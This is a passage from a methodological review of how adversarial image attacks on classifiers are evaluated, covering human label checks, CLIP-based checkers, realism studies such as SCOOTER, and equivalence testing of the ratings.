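$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{5-k} = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 \approx 0.94.$$

A majority vote of five mediocre workers is thus right 94% of the time, and a majority vote of three is right 90% of the time. If the evaluator required all five to agree, only 33% of the images would pass, even though every image in this example has kept its label. Requiring unanimity suits a contest like the one Brown and colleagues proposed, where attackers are supposed to submit unambiguous pictures, but it would make an ordinary attack look much worse than it is.

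The calculation fails when workers make the same mistakes. Suppose people know four fifths of the classes perfectly and always mistake the remaining fifth for a lookalike. Each worker is again right 80% of the time, but so is the majority, however many workers vote. Voting can even lower accuracy. If each worker recognises a certain dog breed only 40% of the time, a majority vote of five workers will recognise it 32% of the time.

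Song and colleagues' results show signs that workers' wrong votes were concentrated on particular images, as one would expect if some of those images really did look like something else. All five workers agreed on about half of the adversarial images. If the workers had been independent and equally reliable on every image, each would have had to be right about 87% of the time to agree that often, and the majority would then have been right about 98% of the time. In fact, the majority confirmed the intended label for only 84% to 92% of the images, depending on the experiment.

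Shared mistakes are a serious problem for ImageNet because many of its classes are breeds and species that untrained people can't tell apart. These mistakes can hide a real change of label or make an unchanged label look changed. For example, workers who call every wolf-like animal a husky will give the same label to a husky and to the timber wolf that an attack turned it into. More workers won't help, but trained annotators or coarser classes might. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) merges similar ImageNet labels for some of its tests, so an attack succeeds only if the classifier's answer is outside the merged group, and people only have to recognise the group.

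### Small changes and class prompts

The labelling study is still needed when the pixel changes are small or the attacker specified what the generator should draw, because the image may not keep its label in either case.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* provides the best evidence on whether small changes preserve the label. Its attack tried to change the digit people see while staying within a limit on pixel changes. For each of 100 MNIST digits, it found the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for slight shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original. An attempt succeeded if at least 70% of the people who judged the image agreed on a new label. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, the attack changed the label of 21% of the digits when each pixel could change by up to 0.3, and 37% when the limit was 0.4.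 When one of the researchers altered digits by hand under the 0.4 limit, the labels of 88% changed. Another version of the attack limited the number of altered pixels instead. It changed the label of 55 of the 100 digits, altering an average of about 26 of the 784 pixels in each successful case. Careless labelling can't explain these results, since all the evaluators agreed on the label for 98 of 100 unaltered digits.

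A limit of 0.4 is far looser than the 8/255 that researchers commonly use for photographs. But the same paper cites a case in which changes of up to 16/255 made a photograph of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. A tighter limit makes such cases rarer, but even a better distance measure would not remove the need for people to check labels. If a measure always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, anyone could label a new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. Finding such a measure is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier.

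A class prompt does not guarantee that the label is preserved either, because the attack works against the prompt. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that does this on purpose. It starts from the observation that photographs that classifiers get wrong without any attack often contain features of the wrong class, so it uses a diffusion model to generate pictures near the boundary between two classes. To make a tiger that a classifier labels "toilet paper", the diffusion model follows the prompt "tiger" and a second prompt that names both tiger and toilet paper, while a classifier's gradient pushes the picture towards the wrong label. A setting called μ determines the weight of the second prompt.

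When Collins and colleagues raised μ from 0 to 0.5, the average success rate across nine classifiers rose from 52.1% to 69.5%, and the images' FID against real ImageNet photographs improved from 67.7 to 61.7. By both measures 0.5 is the best setting, but some of the images contained both classes, and in others the target class had completely replaced the original. They chose μ = 0.2, where they found neither problem when they inspected the images themselves.

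They then showed 60 of the resulting images to 22 people and asked whether each contained the true class, the adversarial class or neither. Of the answers, 91% were the true class, 7% the adversarial class and 2% neither. The 7% suggests that the researchers' own inspection missed some images whose class had changed, or at least some doubtful ones. Because these are percentages of all answers, they don't show whether the adversarial answers were concentrated on a few images or spread across many. People also couldn't answer that an image contained both classes, although the method is known to produce such images at higher settings.

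The study used only 148 ImageNet classes that Collins and colleagues considered easy to recognise, because untrained people do badly on dog breeds and other fine distinctions. By ImageNet's usual numbering, the list still includes more than a dozen dog breeds, among them the Rhodesian ridgeback. The result is therefore weak evidence about the other 852 classes, where a change of label is easiest to miss. This limitation matters more for the untargeted version of NatADiff, which aims for the class whose name is closest in meaning to the true one, likely a similar breed if the image shows a dog.

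Collins and colleagues point out that a real attacker could look through the images and discard any that had changed class. This is a fair point about the attack's danger, but their reported success rates still include those images.

### Letting a model check the label

Having five people label 10,000 images takes 50,000 judgements, so an evaluator might prefer to check the labels with a second classifier. That classifier can err by rejecting images that have kept their label or accepting images that have lost it.

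A checker wrongly rejects an image when the attack that fooled the victim also fools the checker. Song and colleagues' transfer test can be used to estimate how often this happens. They took images that had fooled one hardened digit classifier, kept those whose intended label people had confirmed, and gave them to five other classifiers. The five classified between 77.1% and 95.1% of the images correctly, compared with at least 95.8% of ordinary digits. When the attack also added a little pixel noise, their accuracy fell to between 63.0% and 84.9%. Across both tests, an evaluator using one of these classifiers as the checker would have discarded between 5% and 37% of the valid images. The discarded images would also be the ones that transfer best, so this check penalises strong transfer attacks.

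The problem looks worse on ImageNet. When Collins and colleagues ran untargeted NatADiff against ResNet-50, the images also fooled ViT-H, the largest classifier in their tests, 45.3% of the time. A checker based on ViT-H would reject nearly half of these images, while people saw the true class in 91% of their answers. The human study mixed targeted and untargeted images and covered only the easier classes, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but most of the rejections would probably be wrong.

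Choosing a checker that is hard to fool raises the risk of accepting images whose label has changed. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* gives the example of a certified classifier, proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set under any pixel changes of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the automatic attack altered within this limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. As a checker, it would have approved almost every image, including a 3 that people now read as a 5. Training had made it ignore large pixel changes, including some that changed which digit people saw.

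For house numbers and faces, Song and colleagues also designed the attack to favour images that an auxiliary classifier, trained along with the GAN, assigned to the intended class. They hoped that this classifier's mistakes would be largely unrelated to the victim's. In the version without added noise, people still failed to confirm the intended class for about 16% of the house numbers and 9% of the faces. The auxiliary classifier may have helped, but they report no comparison without it on the same data. Poursaeed and colleagues object that looking for images on which two classifiers disagree lowers image quality.

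Another substitute is CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. It turns an image into a list of numbers u and a piece of text into a list v, and their similarity is

$$\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The evaluator can use CLIP to score how well the adversarial image matches a caption such as "a photo of a tiger", and take a high score as confirmation that the label is preserved. *Defensive Adversarial CAPTCHA* (2025) reports a CLIP score alongside ASR. This method doesn't need a fixed list of classes, but the score is difficult to interpret on its own. A picture containing a tiger and a roll of toilet paper may match the captions for both well, so the evaluator should at least compare the score for the intended label with the scores for other plausible labels.

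CLIP can also be attacked. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) describes single images that score highly for many labels at once, in some cases for hundreds of ImageNet classes. These images have to be built deliberately to fool CLIP, and an attacker targeting a different model has no reason to do that. But weaker effects can arise unintentionally. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) finds that pixel changes too small for people to notice shift CLIP's representation of an image, and that stronger attacks shift it further. This helps detect attacks, but it also means that the score in a label check can change when nothing visible has changed.

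*Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* reports evidence that attacks on ordinary classifiers also affect the CLIP-based score. It therefore generates a non-adversarial image from the same prompt as each adversarial one and measures how similar the two look. This avoids relying on CLIP for the label, but it has the same weakness as other distance measures, because two similar-looking images can belong to different classes. The paper acknowledges that its evaluation may still be inadequate.

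A model can still save work if people check a sample of its decisions. Suppose a checker accepts 800 of 1,000 adversarial images and rejects 200, and the evaluator has people label a random sample from each group. If people confirm the label for 95% of the accepted sample and 40% of the rejected sample, the estimated share of images that kept their label is

$$0.8\times 0.95 + 0.2\times 0.40 = 0.84.$$

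The checker alone would have given 80%. The estimate does not depend on the checker being accurate, because people label the images in both groups. A poor checker only means that the evaluator needs larger samples for the same precision.

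## Designing a study of whether images look real

People can read an adversarial image correctly and still see that something is wrong with it. Participants usually recognised the intended digit in the images by Song and colleagues, but they could usually tell these images from genuine MNIST digits. An evaluator therefore needs a separate study of whether images look real. Researchers have asked this question in several ways, and their scores are not on a common scale.

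### Two images side by side

Song and colleagues paired each adversarial digit with a random real one and asked people to pick out the synthetic digit. Someone who sees no difference will be right half the time, so a score near 50% would mean the adversarial digits pass as real. When the attack targeted Raghunathan and colleagues' defence, people picked correctly 76.8% of the time.

For comparison, Song and colleagues ran the same test with an ordinary pixel attack. Small pixel changes rarely fool a certified classifier, so they raised the limit on those changes until the attack succeeded about as often as their own. This took an ε of 0.31 (on the scale from 0 to 1), which left the digits obviously altered, and people picked them out 92.9% of the time. Against the defence by Kolter and Wong, people picked out the pixel attack's images 87.6% of the time and those from Song and colleagues'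 attack 78.2% of the time.

Matching the success rates first makes the comparison fair, since most attacks can produce more natural-looking images at a lower success rate. The rates were less closely matched for the Kolter and Wong defence, where the pixel attack succeeded 83.5% of the time and Song and colleagues' attack 88.8%. The pixel attack would have needed larger and more visible changes to close that gap, so the reported difference in realism is probably slightly too small.

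A score of 76.8% is also further from 50% than it sounds. Suppose people recognise a share d of the adversarial images for certain and guess on the rest. Their score is then

$$p = d + \frac{1-d}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = 2p - 1.$$

By this crude model, people recognised about 54% of Song and colleagues' digits and 86% of the pixel attack's digits.

The paired format has the advantage that suspicious and trusting participants face the same choice. Even someone who thinks every picture on the internet is fake has to pick one of the two. But the format is artificial, because most viewers see an image without a real one beside it. Participants also know that exactly one of the two is synthetic, so a slight difference in sharpness may decide their answer, even if neither image would have looked suspicious alone.

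Song and colleagues did not test unattacked images from the same GAN, in this study or in their labelling study. If people had identified those images as generated 75% of the time, the attack would have made images almost no easier to recognise as fake.

### One image at a time

Poursaeed and colleagues included unattacked images in their study, showing workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk one picture at a time and asking whether it was real or fake. The workers called 74.7% of the unattacked StyleGAN images real, compared with 74.3% of the adversarial images made with the noise controls and 70.8% of those made with the style controls. Each set had 2,400 images. The 0.4-point difference for the noise controls could easily be due to chance, but the 3.9-point difference for the style controls probably reflects a small loss of realism.

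The attack therefore made StyleGAN's images only slightly less realistic. It is unclear how much less realistic than photographs they already were. The workers also judged 2,400 real photographs, but Poursaeed and colleagues do not report how many they called real. The adversarial images were nearly as convincing as photographs if that figure was 76%, but the generated images were clearly less convincing if it was 95%.

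The missing score for real images matters because people differ in how readily they call a picture fake. Suppose a trusting group calls 95% of photographs and 85% of adversarial images real, while a suspicious group calls 70% and 60% real. The attack would seem much better with the trusting group, even though adversarial images score ten points below photographs in both groups. In the single-image format, an adversarial image's score can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the score the same people gave real images.

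It is easy to overlook this when the answer is a plain yes or no, because 50% looks like a natural benchmark. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, showed eight people single images and asked whether each was original or modified. Their attack, LTA, uses the part of Stable Diffusion that compresses a picture into a short code and expands it again. It adjusts the code until the expanded picture fools a surrogate classifier. The study had 50 untouched photographs and 50 images from each of four attacks:

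| Images | Judged original |
|---|---|
| Untouched photographs | 91.5% |
| DiffAttack | 57.0% |
| GI-FGSM (pixel noise) | 19.2% |
| LTA | 19.0% |
| P2FA (pixel noise) | 11.5% |

The baseline for generated images should be the share of untouched photographs that participants call original, because a participant who couldn't tell the two apart would call the same share of each original, whatever that share was. Participants called 91.5% of the untouched photographs original but only 57% of DiffAttack's images, a gap of 34.5 points. Shaar and colleagues instead give 50% as the chance level, which would put DiffAttack slightly above chance.

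LTA did no better than pixel noise, although its changes are smooth and follow the objects in the picture. But it was a far stronger attack than DiffAttack, with an average transfer success rate of 89.9% against 51.1% when the surrogate was ResNet-50. Unlike Song and colleagues, Shaar and colleagues did not match the success rates, so their study cannot show which method would look better at equal strength. They describe the result as only a directional signal. With eight participants, one who calls every image original can raise a score by up to 12.5 points.

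Compressing a photograph with Stable Diffusion and expanding it again alters it slightly even without an attack, so some of LTA's visible damage may come from the compression. Shaar and colleagues measured this change with automatic scores but did not show participants photographs that had been compressed and expanded without an attack, which would have been another useful control.

### Graded answers

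With a yes-or-no question, someone who is certain an image was modified gives the same answer as someone who barely suspects it. The SCOOTER study by Fazlija and colleagues therefore uses five answers: "definitely modified" (−2), "probably modified" (−1), "unsure" (0), "probably real" (+1) and "definitely real" (+2). This scale measures how sure people are, but not how much they think the image was changed. A small but unmistakable smear and a completely repainted scene can both score −2. An average of 0 could mean that everyone was unsure, or that half the people answered "definitely modified" and half "definitely real", so an evaluator should report how often people gave each answer as well as the average.

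In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead asked participants to rate the severity of artefacts from 1 ("certain that there is no artifact") to 5 (strong artefacts that seriously harm the whole image). Their attack, AIR, protects portraits by changing the lighting and adding faint noise so that face-swapping software fails to copy the person's identity. Ratings of 4 or 5 made up 34.5% of the total for AIR, 61.1% and 74.1% for two competing attacks, and 7.4% for the original portraits.

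Participants objected to unaltered pictures 7.4% of the time, so AIR added about 27 points. Lyu and colleagues conclude that AIR has minimal impact on image quality, which seems generous when participants reported strong artefacts in a third of the ratings. They also take the study as evidence that people accept the changed lighting, although participants never saw a relit portrait beside its original or rated a version with changed lighting and no noise. The competing attacks had a higher noise limit (0.05 against AIR's 0.02), which probably explains part of their worse ratings, but AIR still fooled the face-swapping software far more often.

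The design of Lyu and colleagues' study is better than its conclusion. They used four versions of each of 100 portraits, one original and three attacked, and showed each participant 25 images of each kind. They rotated the versions so that every group of four participants covered all 400 images. This way, nobody judges the same face twice, and an attack can't score well just because its portraits were better to begin with.

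Four studies from 2025 and 2026 show how much designs still vary:

| Study | Participants | Images | Question | Share unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | 330 | Bird photographs, untouched or with one of four levels of pixel change | Which images are altered? | One in five |
| Lyu and colleagues | 72 | 100 portraits in four versions; 100 images per person | How noticeable are the artefacts, from 1 to 5? | One in four |
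| Fazlija and colleagues (SCOOTER) | 346 across six attacks | 50 real and 50 adversarial images per person | Is the image modified or real, from −2 to +2? | Half |
| Shaar and colleagues | 8 | 50 untouched photographs and 50 from each of four attacks | Original or modified? | One in five |

The share of unaltered images can affect people's answers. When most images are altered, people may lean towards answering "modified", but those who expect an even split may call some altered images real to balance their answers.

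### The SCOOTER protocol

SCOOTER has the most detailed published procedure of these studies, and it changed considerably during development. In *How Real Is Real?*, Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024) described a prototype in which participants moved a slider from −100 (certain the image is unmodified) to +100 (certain it is modified). They planned to recruit 690 people for each attack, enough for ten ratings of every image and a 15% reserve for poor data. The final version has the five fixed answers and needs only 50 people per attack, a number Fazlija and colleagues derived from their first three experiments.

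If 50 people each rate 50 adversarial images from an attack, the attack receives 2,500 ratings, which may be fewer than the number of images it produced. For example, 61 participants rated images from Natural Color Fool, and 1,839 of its roughly 2,735 successful images received a rating. This is enough to assess an attack as a whole, but most attacks receive too few ratings to assess individual images.

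Fazlija and colleagues recruit through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants. They use its filters to select people who report being fluent in English and not colour-blind. Participants must use a laptop or desktop computer, turn the screen to full brightness and switch off any blue-light filter.

**Colour-vision test.** Many unrestricted attacks change colours, and colour-blind participants might miss the changes, which would make the attack look better than it is. Participants look at five images made of coloured dots, four with a hidden digit and one without, and say which digit, if any, they see. A single mistake disqualifies them. Many people failed even though they had reported normal colour vision. Many of these had never chosen the answer "I don't see a digit", so the test seems to catch careless readers as well as colour-blind people.

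**Comprehension check.** Participants then read what counts as a modification: filters, recolouring, added or removed objects, noise and unnaturally sharp edges. They also read that the photographs date from the early 2000s and that indoor lighting can give a real picture odd colours. They then see six pairs, each with one real and one edited image, and must identify the edited one in at least five. Someone who guesses has about an 11% chance of passing. Fazlija and colleagues edited these images by hand with an ordinary photo editor, because examples from a real attack would have taught participants to spot that attack.

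After the first experiment, Fazlija and colleagues removed the hardest images from the pairs because too many people were failing the check. The check still selects for skill, because someone who understands the task but is bad at spotting edits will also fail. In one experiment, they also admitted seven people who had found only four of the six edited images. Including their answers changed the average ratings by less than 0.03 points, so this selection may not matter much, though seven people are too few to be sure.

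In the main study, each participant rates 106 images in random order: 50 real photographs, 50 adversarial images from a single attack and six attention checks. The software draws the real and adversarial images independently, so a participant may see both versions of a photograph. There is no time limit, and participants can go back and change an answer.

Participants never say what an image shows, so SCOOTER does not test label preservation. An evaluator could ask a second group to label the same images. Asking the same participants to label the images and judge whether they look real would be cheaper but would lengthen an already repetitive task, and naming the object first might draw attention away from flaws in the background.

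Three of the six attention checks are photographs so severely distorted that any attentive person should rate them −1 or −2. The other three contain a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Anyone who fails two or more checks is excluded. All six appear in the first three quarters of the session, so that people aren't excluded for being tired at the end.

**Other exclusion rules.** Fazlija and colleagues also suggest exclusion rules that they did not apply, such as removing participants who average 2.5 seconds or less per image or give the same answer at least eleven times in a row. However, speed is a doubtful sign of carelessness, because faster participants tended to judge the images more accurately. When Fazlija and colleagues tried combinations of milder limits on their data, the average ratings changed by at most 0.04 points.

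The current rate of pay is £9 an hour, or £2.70 for an expected 18 minutes. Participants who fail a check are paid for the time they have spent: £0.10 if they fail the colour test, £0.90 if they fail the comprehension check and £1.73 if they fail the attention checks. Fazlija and colleagues tell participants about the checks and the lower payment in advance.

The first experiment, on the colour-shifting attack SemanticAdv, shows how many people an evaluator has to invite:

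| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Invited | 128 |
| Failed the colour-vision test | 17 |
| Failed the comprehension check | 16 |
| Failed the attention checks | 5 |
| Left early, did not consent or had technical problems | 16 |
| Completed the study with valid ratings | 74 |

About 42% of the people invited produced no usable ratings. The attention checks excluded only five people, which suggests that the earlier tests had already removed most of the careless participants.

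Fazlija and colleagues estimate that a study costs about £215 per attack. Fifty valid participants cost £135, and payments to excluded people might add £30 or so. The remaining £50 or so is presumably the platform's fee. A study can cost more if the attack is hard to spot. Participants took about 23 minutes on average for AdvPP and ACA, compared with 18 to 19 for the other four attacks, so they suggest paying each participant £3.00 to £3.30 in such cases.

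### How small studies go wrong

The most obvious problem is hand-picked images, since any attack produces a few good ones. Fazlija and colleagues noticed that the example images in the papers on cAdv and Natural Color Fool look less heavily altered than those generated in their own tests. They suggest that the papers may have shown favourable examples, or that the hardened victim network in their tests forced the attacks to make larger changes. An evaluator should draw images at random from all successful attacks and report how many there were.

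Selection bias can also arise when nobody chooses the images. AdvPP succeeded on only 241 of the 2,966 photographs in the SCOOTER set, and these may be unusual, for instance because their subjects are small or blurred. The real photographs in that experiment came from the whole set, so if the 241 originals already looked slightly odd, researchers would wrongly attribute this to the attack. Drawing the real images from the originals of successful attacks would avoid this problem, as long as no participant sees both versions of a photograph.

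Image size can also reveal which images are fake. In the SCOOTER study, DiffAttack's images were 224 by 224 pixels and AdvPP's were 256 by 256, while the real photographs kept their original dimensions. If an evaluator displays these images unaltered, participants may soon learn that small square pictures are fake. Cropping, resizing and compressing the real images to match the generated ones removes this clue.

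Comparing attacks only with each other leaves out real images. Bhattad and colleagues say their user studies found cAdv's images photorealistic "when compared to other attacks", while participants in the SCOOTER study rated them as clearly modified. Both findings can be true because an image may look more natural than those from other attacks and still look fake. Mixing several attacks in one session causes a similar problem. In Shaar and colleagues' study, DiffAttack's images appeared among pictures covered in visible noise, which may have made them seem more natural than they would alone.

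Participants' prior knowledge also affects the results. Fazlija and colleagues wrote their instructions to avoid priming, but they advertised the study with the question "How good are you at detecting modified images?", listed the kinds of edit to look for in the instructions, and rewarded correct answers with a leaderboard. Some of this is unavoidable when the question is whether somebody has modified an image. But the participants were alert and motivated, and casual viewers would probably miss more. Passing such a test is therefore a good result, but an attack that fails it might still fool someone scrolling through a web page.

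Viewing time has a similar effect. Lyu and colleagues showed each portrait for two seconds, which may be too short to notice a deformed ear or garbled lettering in the background. Without a limit, people can search for flaws that an ordinary viewer would miss. Participants in the SCOOTER study spent about six seconds per image on four of the attacks and more than eight on AdvPP and ACA, so they evidently looked longer when the decision was harder. The right viewing time depends on the attack, since a content moderator can zoom in on an image but a driver only glances at a road sign. Evaluators should at least report the limit and how long people took.

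If an evaluator excludes nobody, careless answers nearly always favour the attacker. Suppose attentive people pick the adversarial image out of a pair 90% of the time, but a fifth of the participants click at random. The overall score is then

$$0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 82\%,$$

and the attack appears harder to detect than it is. On a graded scale, random answers pull the averages for real and adversarial images towards each other. A study with enough careless participants would find that almost any attack is imperceptible.

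Finally, readers need to know who the participants were. In the SCOOTER study, the median age was 29 and South Africans were overrepresented. Fazlija and colleagues checked that the ratings led to the same conclusion across age groups and for both sexes. Lyu and colleagues recruited 32 men and 40 women between 20 and 50 through the messaging service Telegram and tested them in one room on the same monitor. This let them control the screen, unlike in an online study, but probably gave them a less varied group. Shaar and colleagues do not say how they found their eight participants. If they recruited colleagues who work on image models, those participants may have known what adversarial noise looks like and spotted it more easily than other people would.

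## Testing whether adversarial and real images are rated alike

After participants rate the images, an evaluator has to decide whether the average rating for adversarial images is close enough to the average for real ones. An equivalence test can show that the two averages are close, while the usual significance test can only show that they differ. Fazlija and colleagues ran an equivalence test on seven attacks, and none passed.

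### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A standard significance test calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference between two averages at least as large as the observed one if the true averages were equal. Researchers usually call a difference significant if p is below 0.05. A higher p-value means the data are compatible with equal averages, but they may be just as compatible with a large difference that the study was too small to detect.

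The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives the example of researchers who make one group of people carry heavy boxes to tire them, and want to confirm that this does not affect their mood. With 15 people in each group, the average mood scores are 4.55 and 4.87, and p is 0.42. Many researchers would report that mood did not differ. With 200 people in each group and the same averages, p would be 0.003.

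Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and nearly all of them relied on a non-significant result. In a study of adversarial images, this mistake would let developers make their attack look imperceptible by recruiting only a few people. A very large study has the opposite problem, because a difference of 0.02 points can be statistically significant even though it would not matter in practice to an attacker.

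### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test starts from the hypothesis that the averages differ by more than a chosen margin, whereas a standard test starts from the hypothesis that they are equal. The averages are judged equivalent only if the data are strong enough to reject a difference that large. The method comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

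Let g be the average rating of real images minus the average rating of adversarial images, and let Δ be the margin. The difference could exceed the margin in either direction, so there are two hypotheses to reject:

- g ≤ −Δ: people rate the adversarial images as more real than the photographs, by at least the margin.
- g ≥ Δ: people rate the photographs as more real than the adversarial images, by at least the margin.

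The procedure, called two one-sided tests or TOST, tests each hypothesis separately. If ĝ is the gap in the sample and s is its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary if other people rated other images, the test statistics are

$$t_L = \frac{\hat g + \Delta}{s}, \qquad t_U = \frac{\hat g - \Delta}{s}.$$

In a large study, the evaluator rejects the first hypothesis at the 0.05 level if t_L is above about 1.65, and the second if t_U is below about −1.65. The attack passes only if the evaluator rejects both. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval for the gap must lie entirely between −Δ and Δ.

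Suppose an attack has a gap of 0.05 points, the standard error is 0.06 and the margin is 0.2. Then t_L is 4.2 and t_U is −2.5, with p-values of about 0.00001 and 0.006, so the attack passes. If the standard error were 0.10, t_U would be −1.5 and its p-value 0.07. The attack would fail with the same gap because the study would be too imprecise to rule out a gap above 0.2.

An attack can also pass an equivalence test when the difference is significant on a standard test. In the larger study of the mood example, mood differs significantly between the groups, but by less than the researchers care about, so the study passes an equivalence test with a margin of 0.5 points (p = 0.048).

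Fazlija and colleagues need both tests because their definition of imperceptibility limits the gap in both directions. An attacker who only wants to avoid suspicion could drop the first hypothesis, because it would not matter if adversarial images looked more real than photographs. Running the second test alone is called a non-inferiority test.

### Differences between raters and between images

The standard error is harder to calculate than it looks because the ratings are not independent. A study with 50 participants produces 5,000 ratings, half of them for real images, but a suspicious participant rates many images low, and a badly distorted image gets low ratings from many participants.

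A linear mixed-effects model allows for both. One suitable model for the rating that person i gives to image j is

$$r_{ij} = \beta_0 + (\beta_1 + v_i)\,a_j + u_i + w_j + e_{ij},$$

where a_j is 1 for an adversarial image and 0 for a real one. The terms have the following meanings:

- β₀ is the average rating of real images.
- β₁ is the average change in rating for adversarial images, so the gap g is −β₁.
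- u_i is how trusting person i is compared with the average participant.
- v_i is how much person i's own gap differs from the average one. People who are good at spotting the attack have larger gaps.
- w_j is how real image j looks compared with others of its kind.
- e_ij is whatever remains, such as a slip of the mouse.

The tutorial *Mixed effects* describes a similar model for people who look at positive and negative pictures, and recommends treating differences between pictures as random if the researcher wants to generalise to new ones. People evaluating an attack nearly always want to generalise, because they are asking how its images look in general. Brysbaert and Debeer (2025), in *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, also treat both participants and stimuli as sources of random variation, so that conclusions extend beyond the stimuli tested.

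Ignoring these differences can make a study look far more precise than it is. Across the first six SCOOTER experiments, individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.30 for real images and 1.17 for adversarial ones. If all 5,000 ratings in a study were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.30^2}{2500}+\frac{1.17^2}{2500}} \approx 0.035.$$

The published p-values for the seventh experiment imply a standard error of about 0.21, six times as large. With the smaller standard error, an attack could pass the test even if its images were clearly worse than photographs.

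Fazlija and colleagues fit a mixed-effects model, then apply the two one-sided tests to its estimate of the gap between ratings of adversarial and real images. A remaining weakness is that a linear model treats the five answers as evenly spaced, while people may not see the step from "unsure" to "probably real" as equal to the step from "probably real" to "definitely real".

### Choosing the margin and the number of people

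Fazlija and colleagues derived both the margin of 0.2 points and the recommended 50 participants from their first three experiments. For each experiment, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants and calculated each group's average ratings. These averages varied little, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.04 points, so they concluded that 50 people were enough. In the experiment where the average for real photographs varied most, the group averages ranged from 0.748 to 1.114, compared with 0.921 for all 74 participants. They therefore treated differences of up to 0.2 as ordinary fluctuation.

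These simulations understate how much the averages would vary with new participants. Two of the experiments had only 61 people each, so any two groups of 50 shared at least 39 members. Dividing the simulated standard deviation by √(1 − 50/N), where N is the number of people in the experiment, gives an estimate of the variation between entirely new groups. For real images, this raises the standard deviation to between 0.06 and 0.07 in all three experiments, about twice the simulated figures.

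Basing the margin on the variation between groups is also a problem, because that variation shows how precisely a study can measure an average, while the margin should be the smallest difference that matters in practice. *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* (Isager and Fitzgerald, 2024) points to methods for finding such a difference, including surveys of experts or of people affected by the decision. Lakens allows researchers to base the margin on their resources, but only when they have no theoretical or practical grounds for choosing one.

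Researchers should also set the margin before they see the results, or they could choose one that gives the answer they want. The 0.2 margin was set before the later experiments but not before the first three, which supplied the data for it. This does not affect the results, since every attack missed the margin by a wide distance.

Whether a margin of 0.2 is too strict or too lax depends on the attacker's goal. The average rating falls by 0.2 if one answer in five drops one step, for instance from "definitely real" to "probably real". That seems harmless for someone who posts a single picture. But the average also falls by 0.2 if 19 images in 20 look perfect and people rate the twentieth "definitely modified" instead of "definitely real". Someone who uploads thousands of such pictures to a moderated website would soon be caught, so the margin is too lax for this attacker.

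The margin is strict in another sense, because few studies are precise enough to meet it. Even if the observed gap is exactly zero, an attack can pass only if the standard error is below about 0.12. For an 80% chance of passing when the true gap is zero, the approximation that Lakens gives implies a standard error of

$$\frac{0.2}{1.645+1.282} \approx 0.07.$$

The seventh experiment's standard error, about 0.21, was too large for it to pass the test, however small the measured gap was. Recruiting more people would only partly reduce this error, because some of it comes from differences between images, and the attack had produced only 108 successful images.

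A truly imperceptible attack would probably be easier to measure precisely, because differences in how well participants spot the changes would no longer add variation. Still, the number 50 was based on how stable the averages were, not on the chance that a good attack would pass. A researcher who expects an attack to pass should calculate that chance first and may need more people, more images or both. Narrower margins require many more people. By Lakens's figures, a simple comparison of two separate groups needs 429 people per group for a margin of 0.2 standard deviations and 1,713 for a margin of 0.1.

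### Ratings of seven attacks

The first six experiments tested white-box attacks. The seventh tested GA-DMI-FSA, a version of the transfer attack by Liu, Zhang and Zhang. Ratings run from −2 to +2, and higher means more real:

| Attack | How it changes a photograph | Average for real images | Average for adversarial images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv (SemAdv) | Randomly shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image | 0.921 | −1.063 | 1.98 |
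| cAdv | Recolours some regions with a network that adds colour to black-and-white pictures | 0.919 | −1.674 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool (NCF) | Recolours each region using realistic colours from a collection of photographs | 1.029 | −1.687 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Alters the image's code in a diffusion model while trying to preserve its layout | 1.000 | −1.386 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Fine-tunes a diffusion model on the photograph, then generates a new version that the victim gets wrong | 0.587 | −0.519 | 1.11 |
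| ACA | Alters the photograph's noise-like code in Stable Diffusion, which can change shape, texture and colour | 0.715 | −1.155 | 1.87 |
| GA-DMI-FSA | Makes the smallest change that fools a separate set of validation models | 0.487 | −0.518 | 1.01 |

AdvPP had the smallest gap of the first six attacks, at 0.587 − (−0.519) = 1.11 points, which is more than five times the margin. NCF's gap of 2.72 points is more than 13 times the margin. All seven attacks would have failed even if Fazlija and colleagues had chosen a margin of one point.

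These results contrast with what the attacks' developers wrote. In *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2024) described AdvPP's changes as difficult for people to detect. Five people who classified adversarial versions of handwritten digits recognised the original digit 92.6% of the time, but this tested whether the images kept their labels, not whether they looked real. Chen and colleagues argue that ACA "inherently guarantees the photorealism" of its images because the diffusion model learned from natural photographs. But Fazlija and colleagues found that ACA often drew the main object abstractly and left out background detail.

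The other attacks also had typical flaws. SemanticAdv tended to add a subtle greyish tint, cAdv left distinct patches of colour, and NCF often recoloured the whole picture. DiffAttack produced unnaturally smooth textures and damaged any writing in the image. AdvPP sharpened edges slightly and deformed parts of the background.

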